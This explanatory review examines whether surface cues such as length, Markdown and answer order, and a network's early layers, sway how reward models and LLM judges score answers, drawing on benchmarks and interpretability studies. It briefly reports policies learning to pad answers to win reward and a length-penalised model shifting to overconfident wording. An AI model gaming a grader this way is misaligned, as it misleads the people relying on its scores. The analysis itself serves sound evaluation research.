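# Do early layers and surface cues decide how language models judge answers?

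## How does a language model turn text into a judgment?

Developers use language models to grade the writing of other language models, then train, select or rank models by the results. The grading model takes a question and one or more candidate answers and returns a score or a choice. The two main kinds of grader are reward models and large language model (LLM) judges. A reward model is a language model trained to give an answer a single number for how much people would prefer it. An LLM judge is an ordinary chat model prompted to rate an answer or pick the better of two.

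Reward models became widespread with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique behind the original ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides RLHF into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow questions. They then collect human comparisons of answers and fit a reward model to them. In the third step, the language model, now called the policy, produces answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the policy's weights so that its answers earn higher scores. A quirk in the scoring can therefore become a pattern in the policy's answers.

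Surface cues are anything that can change while the content of an answer stays the same, such as its length, markup, wording or position. Many researchers suspect that these cues affect the scores models give, and that the first few layers of the network are responsible. To evaluate that suspicion, we need to know how a model produces a score.

### From text to one number

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) gives two answers to the question of why leaves change colour in autumn. One is short, plain and correct: the green pigment fades and other pigments show through. The other is longer, opens with "Sure!", has phrases in bold and attributes red leaves to a made-up "autumn hormone". Suppose the second answer goes into a reward model.

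Software first cuts the question and answer into tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks and symbols. The asterisks that mark bold text in Markdown are tokens too, so formatting enters the network the same way words do. A lookup table then turns each token into a vector called its embedding. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) examines two reward models, one of which, the 32-layer Skywork-Reward, uses embeddings of 4,096 numbers. At this stage, the vector for "Sure" is the same whatever text surrounds it.

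Then come the layers. Each has an attention block and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). At every token position, the attention block computes a weighted mix of information from that position and the ones before it. The MLP works on each position separately and applies the same nonlinear transformation to all of them. Neither block replaces the vector it receives; each adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal computations of neural networks, write one layer as two additions:

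h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

The running vector at each position is the residual stream. After the last layer, it equals the original embedding plus the outputs of every attention block and MLP, setting aside some normalisation steps that rescale the numbers. So an early layer's output stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it. That output can affect the final score directly, as a term in the sum, or indirectly, by changing what later layers compute. Much of the disagreement about early layers arises because experiments differ in which of these effects they measure.

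In these models attention only runs backwards through the text, so the last token is the only one whose vector can draw on the whole answer. That is the vector a reward model uses. To build one, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains, developers take a pretrained language model, remove the part that predicts the next token and put a linear map in its place. This is the reward head:

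r = w·h + b

Here h is the last token's final vector, w is a learned vector of the same length and b is a constant. The head multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, adds up the products and adds b. It gets no information about the text except through h. The invented hormone can therefore lower the answer's score only if h contains some trace of the error, in a direction that w gives weight to. The bold type can affect the score only in the same way.

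### From numbers to preferences

A reward means little on its own. It gets its meaning from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of pairwise comparisons from 1952, which turns two rewards into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose the better answer gets a reward of 2.0 and the worse one 1.0. The difference is 1.0 and σ(1.0) is about 0.73, so the model puts a 73% probability on people preferring the better answer. Now suppose the worse answer is given headings and bullet points, and the reward model adds 1.5 for them. Its reward rises to 2.5, the difference becomes −0.5, and the probability for the better answer falls to 38%.

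Lambert points out that adding the same constant to every reward leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the difference between rewards matters, and a reward of −3 is not bad in itself. The reward model FsfairX gave the false, well-formatted leaf answer −3.0312 and the true, plain one −3.0468. By the formula, the false answer has a 50.4% probability of being preferred and the true one 49.6%, but a procedure that keeps the higher-scoring answer will keep the false one every time.

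Shinoda and colleagues attribute the result to format. They may well be right, but a single hand-picked pair shows only that such a reversal can happen, and these two answers differ in truth as well as in appearance. To measure a surface bias properly, researchers have to hold the content fixed, change the cue and record how the score changes.

A formatting bonus could come from training, which uses pairs of answers where an annotator chose one and rejected the other, and minimises the loss −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected). In the example above, if the annotator chose the better answer, the bonus raises the loss from 0.31 to 0.97, so training on that pair would push the bonus down. Training on a pair where the annotator chose the formatted answer would push it up. The loss depends on which answer the annotator chose, not on why. If annotators mostly chose longer answers, perhaps because those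 answers were more complete, a reward model can lower its loss by giving longer answers higher rewards. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, describes the training as logistic regression on reward differences, and the reward as a stand-in for whatever aspects of the answers the annotators were using in that data.

### Judges that work from a prompt

An LLM judge has the same kind of layers, but it keeps the part that predicts the next token and writes its verdict as text. Lambert reprints the prompt from MT-Bench, a well-known chat evaluation. Under this prompt, the judge should compare two answers impartially on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, explain its comparison briefly, and then answer "A", "B" or tie. The prompt also includes an instruction not to be influenced by the order or length of the answers, so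 the designers evidently expected both to be a problem. Such an instruction doesn't guarantee compliance, and *JudgeStealer* (2026) notes that a judge's output may still vary with the wording of the prompt, the order of the answers and the randomness of text generation.

*JudgeStealer* also describes how the two kinds of grader differ. A judge's criteria are in its prompt, so a user can rewrite them for each task, and it can explain its verdict. A reward model learns its criteria from training data and usually returns only a number. Both can score one answer, compare two or rank a list. Answer order is a surface cue that cannot affect a standard reward model, which processes one answer at a time, but it can affect a judge that compares two answers, because the judge reads them one after the other in a single text.

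Reward models supply the training signal in RLHF. In best-of-N selection, a model writes N answers and the system keeps the one with the highest reward. Reward models also label data. Shinoda and colleagues took five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts and used the highest- and lowest-scoring ones as the "preferred" and "dispreferred" examples for training another model. Judges are used more for evaluation. Leaderboards such as AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard use their verdicts to rank models.

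The division of labour between judges and reward models is not strict. Many developers now use judges to create preference data, although Lambert reports that judges still tend to score lower than dedicated reward models on tests of reward-model accuracy. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026), from Meta, uses judges with written scoring criteria to supply the reward in reinforcement learning. A judge's bias can then distort training as well as model rankings.

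Researchers sometimes describe this as models making value judgments. Here, a value judgment is just a verdict on which answer is better, and the reasons for it can include moral and safety grounds. One judge prompt in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) lists "ethicality" alongside accuracy and creativity. The benchmarks in *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) include two sets of safety and harmlessness comparisons, and Nadaf's test pairs include 200 on safety. In a reward model with a single output, an answer's harmfulness and its number of bullet points both affect the same score, so one can offset the other.

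### Ways of looking inside

Researchers have several methods for finding which parts of a network produce a score. All of them work on activations, the numbers a network computes for a particular input at a particular place.

Attribution estimates how much a component adds directly to the output, without changing the computation. Because the final vector is a sum and the reward head is linear, a researcher can calculate how much one MLP's contribution to that sum raised or lowered the reward. This leaves out any effect the MLP has through later layers.

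Activation patching does change the model's computation. *PatchLens* (2026), a guide for non-experts, uses the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Paris" and "Rome". The researcher runs the first prompt and saves the activations, then runs the second and replaces the activation at one layer and position with the saved one. If the output moves towards "Paris", that activation was enough to carry the difference between the prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that putting activations from an intact run into a corrupted one finds which are sufficient to restore a behaviour, while the reverse swap finds which are necessary for it. With a reward model, the two runs are usually a preferred and a dispreferred answer to the same question, and the researcher measures the change in r.

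Ablation means removing a component, feature or direction, often by setting it to zero or its average value, and measuring how the output changes. A large change means the output depended on what was removed. If the output doesn't change, the result is harder to interpret, because another part of the network may carry the same information.

Steering adds a chosen direction to a model's activations. A common way to find the direction is to take the average activation over one kind of text, such as answers full of bold type, and subtract the average over plain answers. If adding this direction raises the reward, it has some causal influence, though adding it may also disturb other parts of the model's computation.

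A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from a model's activations, such as whether an answer contains a list. Its accuracy shows whether that information can be read from the activations.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to reconstruct an activation vector accurately by combining only a few features from a dictionary of thousands. Many of these features respond to something a person can name, so they are easier to work with than single neurons, which often respond to several unrelated things.

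Probes are the most problematic evidence in arguments about early layers. A successful probe shows that a property is present in a layer, but not necessarily that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues give two reasons for this. The information may be left over from earlier processing and unused by later layers, or the probe may have detected something that only correlates with the property.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured how much the features a probe reads overlap with those the model uses to answer. They took a probe that reads truthfulness from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and split that layer's activations into SAE features. They then ranked the features twice, by how closely each aligned with the probe and by how sensitive the model's True/False answer was to each. Only 12 of the top 100 features appeared on both lists. Ablating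 shared features flipped up to 27% of the model's answers, compared with 6% for features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random ones. These figures overstate the contrast, because the 27% comes from a set of 54 features, and on held-out statements the shared set flipped 12% of answers and the probe-only set 8.5%. Still, a feature's alignment with the probe was a poor guide to whether the model used it.

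Activations can also affect a model's answer even when probes recover little from them. In image models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that patching middle-layer activations changed the answer, though probes could recover little about the count from them.

### Three claims and two meanings of "early"

Barez and colleagues describe a 2014 study of an image network in which the early layers detected edges and the deeper ones detected increasingly complex patterns. The early layers of a language model could similarly detect bold markers and exclamation marks, which are present in the tokens from the start and can be recognized without understanding the answer. But the idea that shallow cues decide the score in the shallow layers combines three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

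1. **Surface cues move the scores.** Changing the cue while keeping the content should change the reward or the verdict. Nobody has to open the network to test this.
2. **The first layers detect those cues.** Probes, SAE features or single neurons in those layers should track length, markup and so on.
3. **The first layers therefore drive the judgment.** Interventions in those layers should change the verdict, and should do so by way of the cue.

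A network could detect surface cues in its early layers without those cues driving its judgment. For example, it could register length in layer 2 and cancel the signal in layer 20. It could also reward length because of something that only its late layers compute. And early layers can be indispensable simply because every later layer works on what they produce, so damage to them disrupts the processing of content as much as the processing of format. Shinoda and colleagues found that neurons whose activity tracks length, bold text and similar cues lie mostly in early layers. This correlation supports the claim that early layers detect surface cues, but leaves open whether that detection drives the judgment.

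"Early" is also ambiguous. It can mean early in the network, roughly layers 0 to 3 of a 32-layer model, or early in the text, like the "Sure!" that opens the false answer about leaves. These are independent, because every token has an activation vector at every layer. "Sure!" still has one at layer 31, and the last token of the answer already has one at layer 0. The opening word can affect the reward only if attention carries its influence to the last token, which can happen in the first layer, in the twentieth, or gradually across many layers.

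## How far do length, formatting and order move the scores?

To test for a surface bias, a researcher changes the cue and keeps the content of the answer fixed. This is hard to do for length, because most edits that shorten an answer also remove content, and two answers by different writers differ in much more than length.

Older benchmarks did a poor job of separating style from quality. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) points out that benchmark builders often took the better answer from a strong language model and the worse one from a weak model, so a reward model can do well by recognising the strong model's style. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) describes a cruder cue in RewardBench, the most widely used test of reward models. In its maths pairs, the preferred answer often puts the final result in a LaTeX box, while the rejected answer puts it after "# Answer". A reward model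 could tell these apart without checking any arithmetic.

### A plain right answer against a polished wrong one

Liu, Yao and colleagues built RM-Bench, a benchmark of 1,327 prompts from chat, coding, maths and safety. Each prompt has one correct answer and one wrong one, and GPT-4o wrote most of both. For chat, the researchers had GPT-4o insert factual errors into a correct answer, and human annotators checked the result. For code and maths, they sampled several answers to the same problem and used unit tests or known solutions to pick a right one and a wrong one. In the safety part, the correct response is to refuse harmful requests and to reply helpfully to harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game.

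Every answer comes in three styles. The original is long and uses Markdown. GPT-4o rewrote it as plain text, then summarised the plain text into a short answer. Three correct versions against three wrong versions makes nine pairs per prompt, which fall into three groups:

- Easy: the correct answer has the richer style, meaning that it is long where the other is short, or formatted where the other is plain.
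- Normal: both answers have the same style.
- Hard: the wrong answer has the richer style.

A model's score is the percentage of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher reward, so guessing gives 50%. A reward model that responded only to correctness would score the same on all three groups, while one that responded only to style would score 100% on Easy, 50% on Normal and 0% on Hard.

The researchers tested nearly 40 reward models. The best on average, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 89.0% on Easy, 74.7% on Normal and 46.6% on Hard. On Hard pairs it scored 28.4% in maths and 30.7% in code, which means it rated a wrong solution with the richer style above a right one about seven times in ten.

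A score below 50% on Hard pairs means that style typically counts for more than correctness. Suppose that being correct adds c to an answer's reward, that the richer style adds s, and that everything else is noise, as likely to help one answer as the other. Apart from the noise, the correct answer in a Hard pair leads by c − s, so it wins more than half the time only if c is larger than s. Correctness still raises the model's scores, as the 74.7% on Normal pairs shows.

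The sigmoid from the Bradley–Terry model can be used to estimate c and s roughly. Its inverse converts 89.0% into a reward gap of 2.09 and 46.6% into one of −0.14. Solving c + s = 2.09 and c − s = −0.14 gives c = 0.98 and s = 1.11. As a check, a gap of 0.98 predicts 73% on Normal pairs, close to the measured 74.7%. The calculation combines easy and difficult prompts, and both estimates are relative to the noise in the model's scores, so they allow only rough comparisons.

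Liu, Yao and colleagues show the same effect in a single sentence. The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave a score of 4.48 to a correct statement that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement", which makes the statement false, lowered the score by only 0.01, to 4.47. Adding a clause to the false version about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics then raised it by 0.19, to 4.66. The researchers picked this example, but both edits are very small.

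Some reward models score qualities such as correctness and verbosity separately, but a separate correctness score does not always distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Liu, Yao and colleagues plotted both scores for Nemotron-340B and found that the correctness score clearly separated the two groups only in the safety domain. In maths and code, the groups largely overlapped.

RM-Bench does not hold content perfectly fixed. In chat, the short correct answers average 40 tokens and the Markdown versions of the wrong ones average 489, so a reasonable person might prefer the longer answer despite its error. The rewriting into plain text also changed more than the formatting. In the safety domain it cut the correct answers from 385 tokens to 172, and removing asterisks and hash signs can hardly account for a drop of more than half. The comparison is cleanest in code, with 664 tokens in Markdown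 and 628 in plain text. Hard accuracy is low there too, but Skywork-Reward averaged only 54.5% on code overall, and when a model barely detects correctness, even a small style bonus is enough to decide the pair.

Liu, Yao and colleagues tested whether these effects carry over from reward models to the policies trained with them, using four reward models. The reward models with higher Hard accuracy in chat had trained policies whose results depended less on style. Across maths, code and safety tasks, RM-Bench scores correlated with the policies' performance at 0.55, compared with 0.21 for RewardBench. The researchers call the 0.55 correlation strong in their abstract, which overstates a result from four reward models with a p-value of 0.07.

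### Where the length bias came from, and who still has it

Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, trace length bias back to the earliest language reward models, in 2020. They also cite *A Long Way to Go* (2024), by Singhal and colleagues, which found that the longer answer was chosen 56–63% of the time in open preference datasets. In reward models trained on such data, reward correlated strongly with length.

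A mild length imbalance in the preference data can easily produce a strong correlation between length and score. Suppose a reward model has learned nothing about a pair except that the longer answer wins 60% of the time. Its loss is lowest when it gives the longer answer a lead of about 0.4, because σ(0.4) is 0.60. That lead is small, but the model applies it to every pair, so it ranks the longer answer first 100% of the time, although people chose it only 60% of the time. A real reward model also uses other features, so the effect is weaker, but the longer answer still wins whenever the other evidence is thin.

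Wang and colleagues' own reward model still has the problem. They trained Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, on an earlier public preference dataset from Skywork, a Chinese developer, and it scored 42.4% on Hard, slightly worse than the leading model of 2024.

Training on other data gives very different results. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a new series of reward models on 26 million pairs that people and language models had checked. For an experimental version, they added pairs that the checks had rejected, with the preferred and dispreferred answers swapped. The table gives RM-Bench accuracies in per cent, followed by c and s calculated as above.

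| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Correctness (c) | Style (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct (2024) | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 0.6 | −0.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B (2025) | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (2025) | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| The same, experimental version (2025) | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 | 3.2 | 0.5 |
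| Gemma 2 9B, by Wang and colleagues (2026) | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 0.8 | 1.1 |

The smallest V2 model scores above 50% on Hard because it detects correctness slightly better than the 2024 model, though its style bonus is nearly as large. The 8B models detect correctness better and also have a smaller style bonus. Relative to the noise, correctness counts for about three times as much in the experimental version as in the 2024 model, and style for about half as much. A good deal of the gain on Hard comes from better detection of correctness, so the results only partly support Liu, Zeng and colleagues' interpretation of them as a sign of "more debiased representations of preferences".

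The 2024 Skywork model and its 8B successor are also built on the same Llama network, but style outweighs correctness in only one of them. So training, rather than architecture, determines how much whatever the network's early layers detect counts towards the reward.

SOLAR is the exception, because it does better when the correct answer is the plainer one. It is a chat model whose developers trained it directly on preferences, and Liu, Yao and colleagues turned its output probabilities into rewards. A reward model's surface bias can favour short, plain answers as well as count against them.

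More recent scores are less useful for measuring the effect of style. In *RightDiff* (November 2026), Chen, Huang and colleagues trained an 8B judge to list the differences between two answers before deciding which of those differences matter. It averages 76.1% on RM-Bench, against 72.5% for GPT-4o. They describe it as better than all open-source reward models, but their comparison leaves out Skywork-Reward-V2, whose 8B models had reached 92.8% and 96.0% more than a year earlier. They report results by domain and not by difficulty, so readers can't calculate the style bonus.

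### Five judges, with answers that should tie

An LLM judge can declare a tie, which allows a cleaner test. If two answers are equally good and differ in only one surface cue, any consistent preference is a bias. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*) tested five judges this way. The experiments date from spring 2025, so the models are no longer current.

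Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the test pairs, based on 50 questions about maths, coding, facts, creative writing and following instructions. In the style pairs, one answer is in Markdown and the other gives the same content in plain prose. Each judge saw every style pair in both orders. In the length pairs, one answer averages 64 words and the other is an expanded version averaging 178 words, meant to add elaboration but no new facts. Soumik's bias score is the share of verdicts for the answer with the cue minus the share against it. Zero means no net preference, and +1 means the judge always picks the answer with the cue.

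| Judge | Markdown over prose | Longer over shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Four of the five judges strongly favour Markdown. A score of +0.76 measures how often the judge chose Markdown, not how strongly it preferred it. If a judge seldom declares ties, a slight preference will decide almost every pair. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, declared ties in only 3% of 400 comparisons from MT-Bench, while the human labels had 24% ties. Reluctance to declare ties can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Sonnet 4 declared them as often as the humans did and still scored +0.68 for Markdown. These pairs show only that formatting decides between equal answers. The Hard pairs in RM-Bench test whether it can also lead a judge to choose a wrong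 answer over a correct one.

The length results are less certain than the table suggests. Claude's score of −0.12 comes from 50 pairs, so it amounts to six more verdicts for the shorter answer than for the longer one. With that few pairs, chance alone can shift the score by up to about 0.28 either way. Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly prefer longer answers, while Claude and GPT-4o show no clear preference. In 16 of the 50 pairs, the "expanded" answer came out shorter than the original. Soumik scored each verdict by which answer was actually longer, but in those 16 pairs the longer answer isn't the padded one.

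The sign of the length bias also depends on the prompt. When Soumik told the judges to reason step by step before deciding, GPT-4o's bias went from −0.04 to +0.26 and Claude's from −0.12 to +0.06. It is therefore a bit misleading to treat length bias as a property of the model alone, and a developer who changes the prompt has to measure it again.

The same instruction reduced the Markdown bias from +0.76 to +0.60 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and from +0.68 to +0.49 in Claude. Soumik's most successful method on MT-Bench combined step-by-step reasoning with scores on five criteria, and ran each comparison in both orders. It had less effect on the Markdown bias, which fell only slightly in Gemini 2.5 Pro, to +0.74, and in Llama, to +0.35. Claude's agreement with human labels rose from 58.0% to 69.5%, the largest gain on MT-Bench, but its Markdown bias also rose slightly, to +0.73, so better agreement with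 people evidently doesn't guarantee a smaller surface bias.

### Does the first answer have an advantage?

Soumik tested order by giving the judges the same answer in both positions. None of the five favored either position by more than 0.04. This was surprising because earlier studies had emphasized position bias. Soumik suggests that better instruction tuning has mostly removed it.

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, reports what looks like the opposite. For each of 29 tasks, Yagubyan asked two OpenAI judges 50 times which of two good answers was better. GPT-4o-mini gave most of its votes to answer A, which the paper describes as the one presented first, in 21 of the 29 tasks (p = 0.024). On Soumik's scale that would be roughly +0.45. GPT-4.1-mini did so in 17 tasks, which is well within chance.

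GPT-4o-mini wrote every answer A and GPT-4o wrote every answer B, so when GPT-4o-mini voted for A, it was voting for its own writing. Yagubyan acknowledges that this could explain part of the result. It is also unclear whether A always came first, because according to the description of the method, the order of the answers was random from trial to trial. If A did change places, a majority for A shows a preference for one model's answers and reveals little about order. If A always came first, order can't be separated from authorship. In either case, 21 out of 29 is weak evidence for a first-position bias.

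Soumik's test could err in the other direction and miss sensitivity to order, because two identical answers are easy to recognise as a tie. A judge that handles them correctly may still change its verdict with the order when two different answers are similar in quality. Soumik's own data show signs of this. When the judges compared the MT-Bench answers in both orders and any disagreement counted as a tie, the share of ties rose by 8 to 18 percentage points, depending on the judge. A judge's average position bias can be near zero even when order affects its verdicts, if it favours the first answer in some pairs and the second in others.

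Not all of those changed verdicts are due to order, because judges also give different verdicts on identical input. Yagubyan found that at the default randomness setting, an average of 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict on the same task. With that setting at zero, the figure was 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Soumik used a setting close to zero, so a few points of the 8 to 18 are probably noise.

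The counting method also matters. Soumik counted single verdicts, while Yagubyan counted the majority of 50. If a judge picks the first of two otherwise evenly matched answers 55% of the time, the bias is only +0.10 on Soumik's scale, but the first answer will win the majority of 50 trials in about seven tasks out of ten. This could explain only part of the gap, because some of Yagubyan's tasks were close to toss-ups but about half had a fairly stable winner.

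Yagubyan also had the judges score each answer separately, from 1 to 10. The average scores of the two answers differed by only 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini, yet the judges kept picking winners when they compared the answers directly. Surface cues have the most influence in this situation, because when a judge sees almost no difference in quality but has to choose, a very small effect from order, length or formatting is enough to decide the choice.

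### When a longer answer deserves a higher score

Longer answers are often better because they cover more, and headings and lists help people read. A good judge should consider how complete and readable an answer is, so we need to work out how much of the measured effect is bias and how much is correct judgment.

Soumik's study also tests length with a second set of pairs, made by cutting off 25 thorough answers, averaging 485 words, at the end of a sentence to leave about 182 words. The longer answer in each pair is better because the other is missing its second half or more. The five judges chose the complete answer 88% to 100% of the time, but a judge that simply picked the longer text would score 100%, so this result needs to be read alongside the padded pairs. Claude and GPT-4o chose complete answers over truncated ones and, at least under the basic prompt, did not favor padding. They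 seem to have responded to what the extra words contained. Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the longer answer in both sets, so length itself has some influence on their choices.

The Markdown scores vary by topic in a way that gives the objection some support. Claude and Gemini 2.5 Pro both scored +1.00 on the maths questions, meaning they chose the Markdown version every time. On creative writing, Claude scored 0.00 and Gemini +0.25, while GPT-4o preferred prose, at −0.45. Each figure rests on only 20 verdicts, but the pattern is roughly what one would expect if the judges were tracking readability, since numbered steps help with a derivation and don't help with a short story.

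Soumik compared the judges with two human annotators on 30 of the style pairs. The annotators chose the Markdown version 57% of the time, while four of the judges chose it between 73% and 97% of the time, and GPT-4o 53%. Soumik concludes that the four are biased. The gap is large, but Soumik was one of the two annotators, and they agreed with each other on only 53% of the pairs. The judges' higher percentages could also reflect consistency. If Markdown makes an answer slightly more readable, people with different tastes might choose it 57% of the time, while a perfectly consistent judge with the average taste would choose it every time. A preference for Markdown would count against the judges if it overrode something people care about more, but these pairs don't test for that.

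Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give a formal definition that helps here. Let R be the true quality of an answer y to a prompt x, and let φ₁, φ₂ and so on be measurable features of the answer, such as its length. A feature φᵢ is spurious if the expected quality

E[R(x, y) | x, all features other than φᵢ]

does not depend on φᵢ. In plain terms, once the prompt and all the other features are known, learning the length as well tells you nothing more about how good the answer is.

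By this definition, whether length is spurious depends on which other features are on the list. If nobody has measured completeness, length stands in for it and counts as relevant, but once completeness is on the list, length may add no further information. It also depends on which answers are under study. Length is good evidence of quality when people write more only because they have more to say. It is much weaker evidence after a policy has learned to pad its answers for reward, although the reward model still gives length as much weight as before.

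Lamparth and colleagues found that simply penalizing a model for length isn't safe. They trained a small Llama model with a strong reward model and subtracted a penalty for each token. The answers got shorter, as intended, but the model also became overconfident. Its accuracy fell on open-ended factual questions and stayed the same on multiple-choice ones. They attribute this to the training pressure moving from length to confident wording. The accuracy may also have fallen because some of the lost words were useful.

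Chen and colleagues use a simpler rule, under which their judge should count a difference between answers only if it affects factual correctness, the validity of the reasoning or an explicit requirement in the prompt. Length and formatting don't count unless the prompt asks for them, so a table counts only if the user requested one. The rule is easy to apply but probably too strict, since an answer gets no credit for making a long derivation easier to follow.

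The objection is strongest for the Markdown scores on technical questions, because it may be sensible to prefer the more structured of two equally correct answers. The preference for padded answers is harder to defend. The maths results in RM-Bench are the hardest to defend, because extra length or headings don't make a wrong solution right, yet the best reward model of 2024 preferred wrong solutions with these features about seven times in ten.

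## Can one word or the opening of an answer decide its score?

A surface cue can be a property of the whole answer, such as its length or formatting, but it can also be a single word or a stock opening phrase. There are too many possible answers to test every word in each one, but researchers can test every answer that is one token long.

### Every token as a complete answer

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, ran that test on ten open reward models from the upper part of the RewardBench leaderboard. Five developers made them by adapting language models (the "base models") from two families, Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3. The researchers gave each reward model the main prompt, "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", with every token in its vocabulary as the answer, one at a time, and sorted the tokens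 by reward. Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens and Llama 3's about 128,000, including pieces of words, emoji and fragments of code.

Two small reward models from the same developer produced quite different rankings. The Gemma-based one put "LOVE" first, at 4.59, and also gave high rewards to "felicity", "wonder" and "sonder" (the realisation that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own). The Llama-based one put "freedom" first, at 3.36. The Gemma-based model ranked mostly slurs and words for violent crime at the bottom, while the Llama-based one ranked mostly code there, with ".assertFalse" last at −11.44.

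The contrast between "love" and "freedom" is not typical, since eight of the ten models ranked some spelling of "love" first, including four of the six built on Llama. One 8B model's second choice was the end-of-text marker, which amounts to an empty answer.

Changing a word's capitalization is a better test of surface bias than swapping "love" for "freedom", which changes the answer's meaning. In the small Llama-based model, "LOVE" scored 3.25, "Love" 2.67 and "love" 2.28. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between "LOVE" and "love" corresponds to a 73% probability that people would prefer "LOVE". But the same model ranked "freedom" slightly above "Freedom", so it doesn't consistently favor capitals. In the Gemma-based model, the gap between "LOVE" and "love" was only about 0.25.

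Developers trained all ten models to predict human preferences, but the models ranked topics differently. Christian and colleagues compared their rankings of about 7,500 topics from EloEverything, a website where visitors choose between two Wikipedia topics. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ between two reward models was 0.55, which means they ordered a little over three quarters of the pairs the same way. "Unconditional love" came first in five models, "Sports bra" in one and the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* in another.

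Agreement with the website's visitors was lower, at 0.29, or about 65% of pairs. The visitors' favourite, "Universe", had an average rank of 320 among the models. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the site shows pictures and asks "Which do you rank higher?", which people can interpret in many ways. The disagreement among the models is harder to explain this way, since they all got the same prompt and list.

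### The same word under different questions

Christian and colleagues also asked for the "best" and the "worst" thing ever, and compared the rewards with a list that rates the sentiment of words from −5 to +5. When the prompt asked for the greatest or best thing, positive words scored higher. Rewards also rose more steeply with sentiment among positive words than among negative ones in eight of the ten models for "greatest" and nine for "best". For "worst", negative words scored higher, and the slope was steeper among negative words in five models.

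The researchers compare this to a framing effect in people, who pay most attention to attractions when choosing between two holidays but more attention to drawbacks when deciding which one to cancel. Annotators are usually asked which answer is better, so the researchers suggest that training may leave reward models less able to tell bad answers apart. They didn't test this, and half the models don't show the reversal. A more benign possible explanation is that differences among good things matter more when someone asks for the best one.

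A word's score depends on the prompt, so a reward model can't produce it by attaching a fixed bonus to each word. The model has to combine the word with the question, which attention can do in any layer, including an early one.

Some tokens behaved as if they had a fixed bonus or penalty. "Sonder", "depends" and "impossible" scored well as answers to both the best and the worst thing ever, and many code fragments scored badly as answers to both. This makes sense for "depends", which is a fair reply to either question.

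### Common words and names of groups

Christian and colleagues found that more frequent words got significantly higher rewards in eight of the ten reward models for "greatest", all ten for "best" and seven for "worst". A reward model should have no reason to favour a word just because it is common. They call this preference a "mere-exposure effect", after the human tendency to like what is familiar, and suspect that it comes from the base models, which learned to predict common words.

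However, positive words are more common in English, and when the researchers controlled for sentiment, the counts changed to five, two and eight. The effect is fairly well supported only for the negative prompt, then. Common words may also be better answers, since most people would find "love" a more natural reply than "felicity".

The results for identity terms are more troubling. The small Llama-based model ranked "homosexuals" second from last among about 128,000 tokens, below "jihadists". In the EloEverything comparison, visitors ranked "Black people" about 203rd, while the models ranked the term 6,591st on average.

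The researchers suggest this happens because names of groups appear often in hateful answers that annotators rejected, and less often in neutral or approved ones. A reward model can then lower its loss by penalizing the word itself, just as it can learn to reward length. This explanation is plausible, but it hasn't been tested because developers documented their training data poorly.

A group of people is an odd answer to a question about the greatest thing ever, which could explain a low reward but not a rank below meaningless code. When the researchers searched for the lowest-scoring answers of two or three tokens in the small Gemma-based model, "Jews" appeared in answers to both the "greatest" and the "worst" prompt. A developer would certainly want a low reward for that answer to the "worst" prompt. A similar penalty under the opposite prompt suggests that the model is reacting to the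 word and largely ignoring the question.

### How much comes from the base model

The 2025 study found weak evidence that the base model shapes these rankings. Models close together on the leaderboard often shared a base model and size, so the researchers could hardly separate the effects. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) followed up in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* with more prompts and with reward models they trained themselves.

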